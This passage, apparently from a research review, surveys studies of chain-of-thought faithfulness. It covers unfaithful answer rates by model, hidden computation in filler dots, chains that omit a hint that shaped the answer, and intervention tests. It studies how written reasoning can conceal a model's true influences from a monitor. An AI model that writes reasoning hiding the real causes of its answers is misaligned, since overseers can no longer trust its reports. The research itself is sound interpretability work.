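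These are the shares of unfaithful pairs:

| Model | Unfaithful | Model | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
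| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning mode | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

An earlier version of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. A person who checked a sample of the final pairs still judged about 2% of them ambiguous. Nine of the 16 rates are below 2%, so ambiguity could account for much of the remaining rate in those models, though not for the 13.49% rate.

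In a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model cited the same facts for both wordings and changed only the argument. This is evidence against the explanation that the models only recalled different facts for each wording, without any bias towards Yes or No. Probes of the models' internal states could also partly predict the bias before the reasoning began.

Such a chain can still have tightly linked steps. A bias towards No may affect only the model's choice of an argument that ends in No. Once the model has written that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, the comparison follows from those two statements. Moving the river to Chile in the text might well change the next step and the answer. All three kinds of dependence would be present, but none would reveal that the model chose the hemisphere argument because it led to No. Reversing the question reveals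 this because it changes the suspected cause rather than a step in the chain.

Models seem to write reasoning for an answer they already have more often on some tasks than on others. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* uses probes to detect when a model's internal states already contain the final answer while it continues to write. This "performative" reasoning varies with the difficulty of the task, and stopping early saved up to 68% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. For multi-step arithmetic, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models work out the answer step by step as they write their reasoning.

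### Answers that depend on meaningless text

An answer can depend on the tokens before it even when they contain no reasons. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a 34-million-parameter model on 3SUM. The model has to decide whether a list of digit tuples contains three whose sum in each position ends in zero, as with (0,1), (1,0) and (9,9). With dots before the answer, the model was right 100% of the time on problems it couldn't solve when it answered immediately.

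The dots give the model more positions at which to compute. At each dot, it can add one pair of inputs. In the next layer, it can check whether a third input completes the sum. At the answer, it can check whether that check succeeded at any dot. No pair depends on another, so the model can process them all in parallel.

Pfau and colleagues contrast filler dots with chains in which a later step needs an earlier result. In theory, a long enough written chain lets a transformer solve some inherently serial problems that it couldn't solve with any practical number of dots. Training on ordinary serial chains also didn't teach the model to use dots. So dependence between steps affects which problems a model can solve, even though extra tokens can improve an answer without it.

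Commercial models of the time did not benefit from dots, but some later ones do. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on linked equations, such as finding 3y − 79 when x = 51 and y = 2x − 21. Adding dots raised accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% for DeepSeek and from 18.4% to 36.4% for Kimi. The researchers then replaced DeepSeek's stored internal values at the dots with those from a similar problem that had a different y. This changed the answer 34.7% of the time, but produced the other problem's answer only 6.4% of the time.

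Order can also matter in meaningless text. When DeepSeek had to recall a fact and add a number to it, counting up from 1 before answering raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Scrambled numbers raised accuracy by about 10 points less. A reordering test would therefore detect order sensitivity in text that contains no argument.

Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values from DeepSeek's internal states. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared there just before the model wrote it. With dots as filler instead, the values were spread across the dots in a pattern closer to that of answering immediately. This suggests that the written steps took part in the calculation on these equations.

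Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, separate a trace's meaning from its usefulness in training. They trained transformers from scratch to write a trace that a program could check, followed by a solution. Models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid ones before correct solutions. Models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *Position* (2025) argues for similar reasons against describing intermediate tokens in human terms, such as "thoughts" or "reasoning traces". The finding about unrelated traces may not extend to ordinary mathematics. When Li, Cao and colleagues replaced the steps in their training data with steps from other traces, the model ended up worse than before training.

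### Genuine reasoning without dependence between steps

Reasoning can be genuine even when no step depends on another. For example, a model may list five accurate observations about a film that together support its verdict, and it may reach that verdict by weighing them. If nothing else influenced the verdict, the list is a complete account of the model's reasons.

Low order sensitivity, like that Wang and Wei found on multiple-choice questions, is therefore a poor reason to call a chain fake. A better test of a chain that lists observations is to reverse one of them, for example by making the reviewer dislike the lead actor, and check whether the verdict moves in the right direction.

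### The dispute over chains as explanations

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. Their main argument is that a transformer computes many things in parallel, while a chain presents a single sequence, so at best the text describes one of several routes to the answer.

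Researchers who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a rough estimate of the sum with more exact addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. The model gave this explanation after answering, so it is weaker evidence about chains that models write before they answer.

Barez and colleagues still see value in a chain that is causal but incomplete, because the visible steps at least contributed to the answer. They recommend testing whether chains are causal and continuing to use them for communication.

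*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that much of the evidence against the faithfulness of reasoning chains confuses an incomplete chain with an unfaithful one. Many studies plant a hint, keep the cases where the model follows it, and call the chain unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. By that rule, at least 80% of chains from three small models were unfaithful. But replacing those chains with dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint, so the chains were contributing to the answer.

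They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through a chain that never mentions it:

indirect effect = P(h | q, c_h) − P(h | q, c),

where h is the hinted answer, q is the question without the hint, c is the chain the model wrote without the hint and c_h is the chain it wrote with the hint. If c_h makes the hinted answer more likely even after the hint has gone from the question, the chain carries some of its influence. For hints attributed to a professor, this effect was reliably above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

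This is good evidence that a reasoning chain can affect the answer without mentioning every influence on it, but it doesn't show that the chain is complete. A person monitoring the model would want to catch a chain that leads it to a hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one chain in a group of up to 32 would mention the hint. For the professor hints, this chance rose with group size. With groups of 16, it approached 90% for Gemma but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take the rise as a sign of incompleteness because they think occasional honesty wouldn't produce it. But if each chain had only a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The curves for two other kinds of hint stayed nearly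 flat, which fits a rate close to zero. In any case, a monitor usually reads only one chain.

The model that judged whether chains mentioned a hint had only 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Barez and colleagues themselves discuss a different reply, that an explanation can be useful even if the model didn't follow it. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook argument in the chain, however the model reached the diagnosis. This works when the reader can verify the whole argument, because its validity doesn't depend on the model. It doesn't help someone predict how the model will behave in the next case. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly consider chains better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

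### When the test changes the mechanism

Another problem with interventions is that a model may process an altered chain differently from a normal one. Kang and colleagues studied this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, using 256 additions of three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641 next.

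It did so in only 21.1% of the sums. They then fixed the model's attention to patterns recorded from unaltered chains, and the figure rose to 73.3%. With patterns from altered chains, it was 14.7%, so fixing the attention alone didn't cause the rise. They conclude that the model shifts its attention away from a number that looks wrong, and that a test can therefore hide a dependence that exists in normal use.

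Another result in their appendix points to a simpler remedy, which is to alter every copy of a number. When they changed both copies of 511 to the same wrong number, the next sum reflected the error 100% of the time. Changing only one copy had made the text contradict itself. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the total never changed the final answer, but changing the last two did so 99.2% of the time. The written results evidently mattered a great deal as long as they agreed. Redundancy elsewhere in a chain can also restore the answer, as *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found.

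The attention result comes mainly from one step of an easy task, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern or none. Fixing the attention is itself an unnatural intervention. A model may also react less to subtler edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models were only modestly accurate at detecting edits and struggled to identify what had changed. A model's attention could still shift in response to an edit that the model can't report.

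### What each pattern of results allows

The table below lists the possible results of altering one step. "Text linked" means that a reader would see a later step as using the altered one. No pattern in the table shows that the reasoning is valid or complete. Establishing validity requires checking the argument, and establishing completeness requires changing suspected causes outside the chain.

| Text linked | Later steps change | Answer changes | Conclusion allowed | Rival explanations left |
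|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model used the step | A bias chose the premises, or the edit disrupted the model in some other way |
| Yes | Yes | No | The step shaped the chain, but this answer didn't need it | The model had already settled on the answer, the chain contains another route, or the model corrected the error |
| Yes | No | Yes | The step affected the answer without going through the later steps tested | The model copied the altered value, or the measure of later steps missed a small change |
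| Yes | No | No | The test found no use of the step | The chain is only presentation, another line repeats the step, or the model's attention shifted away from the edit |
| No | Yes | Yes | The step influenced the reasoning without being a premise | It set a plan, or its wording prompted similar wording later |
| No | Yes | No | The step influenced how the model wrote the chain | Different routes led to the same answer, or the change was random variation |
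| No | No | Yes | The step contributed to the answer independently of the other steps | It was one of several separate reasons, a misleading cue, or a place for hidden computation |
| No | No | No | This answer didn't need the step | Other reasons outweighed it, or it matters only together with other steps |
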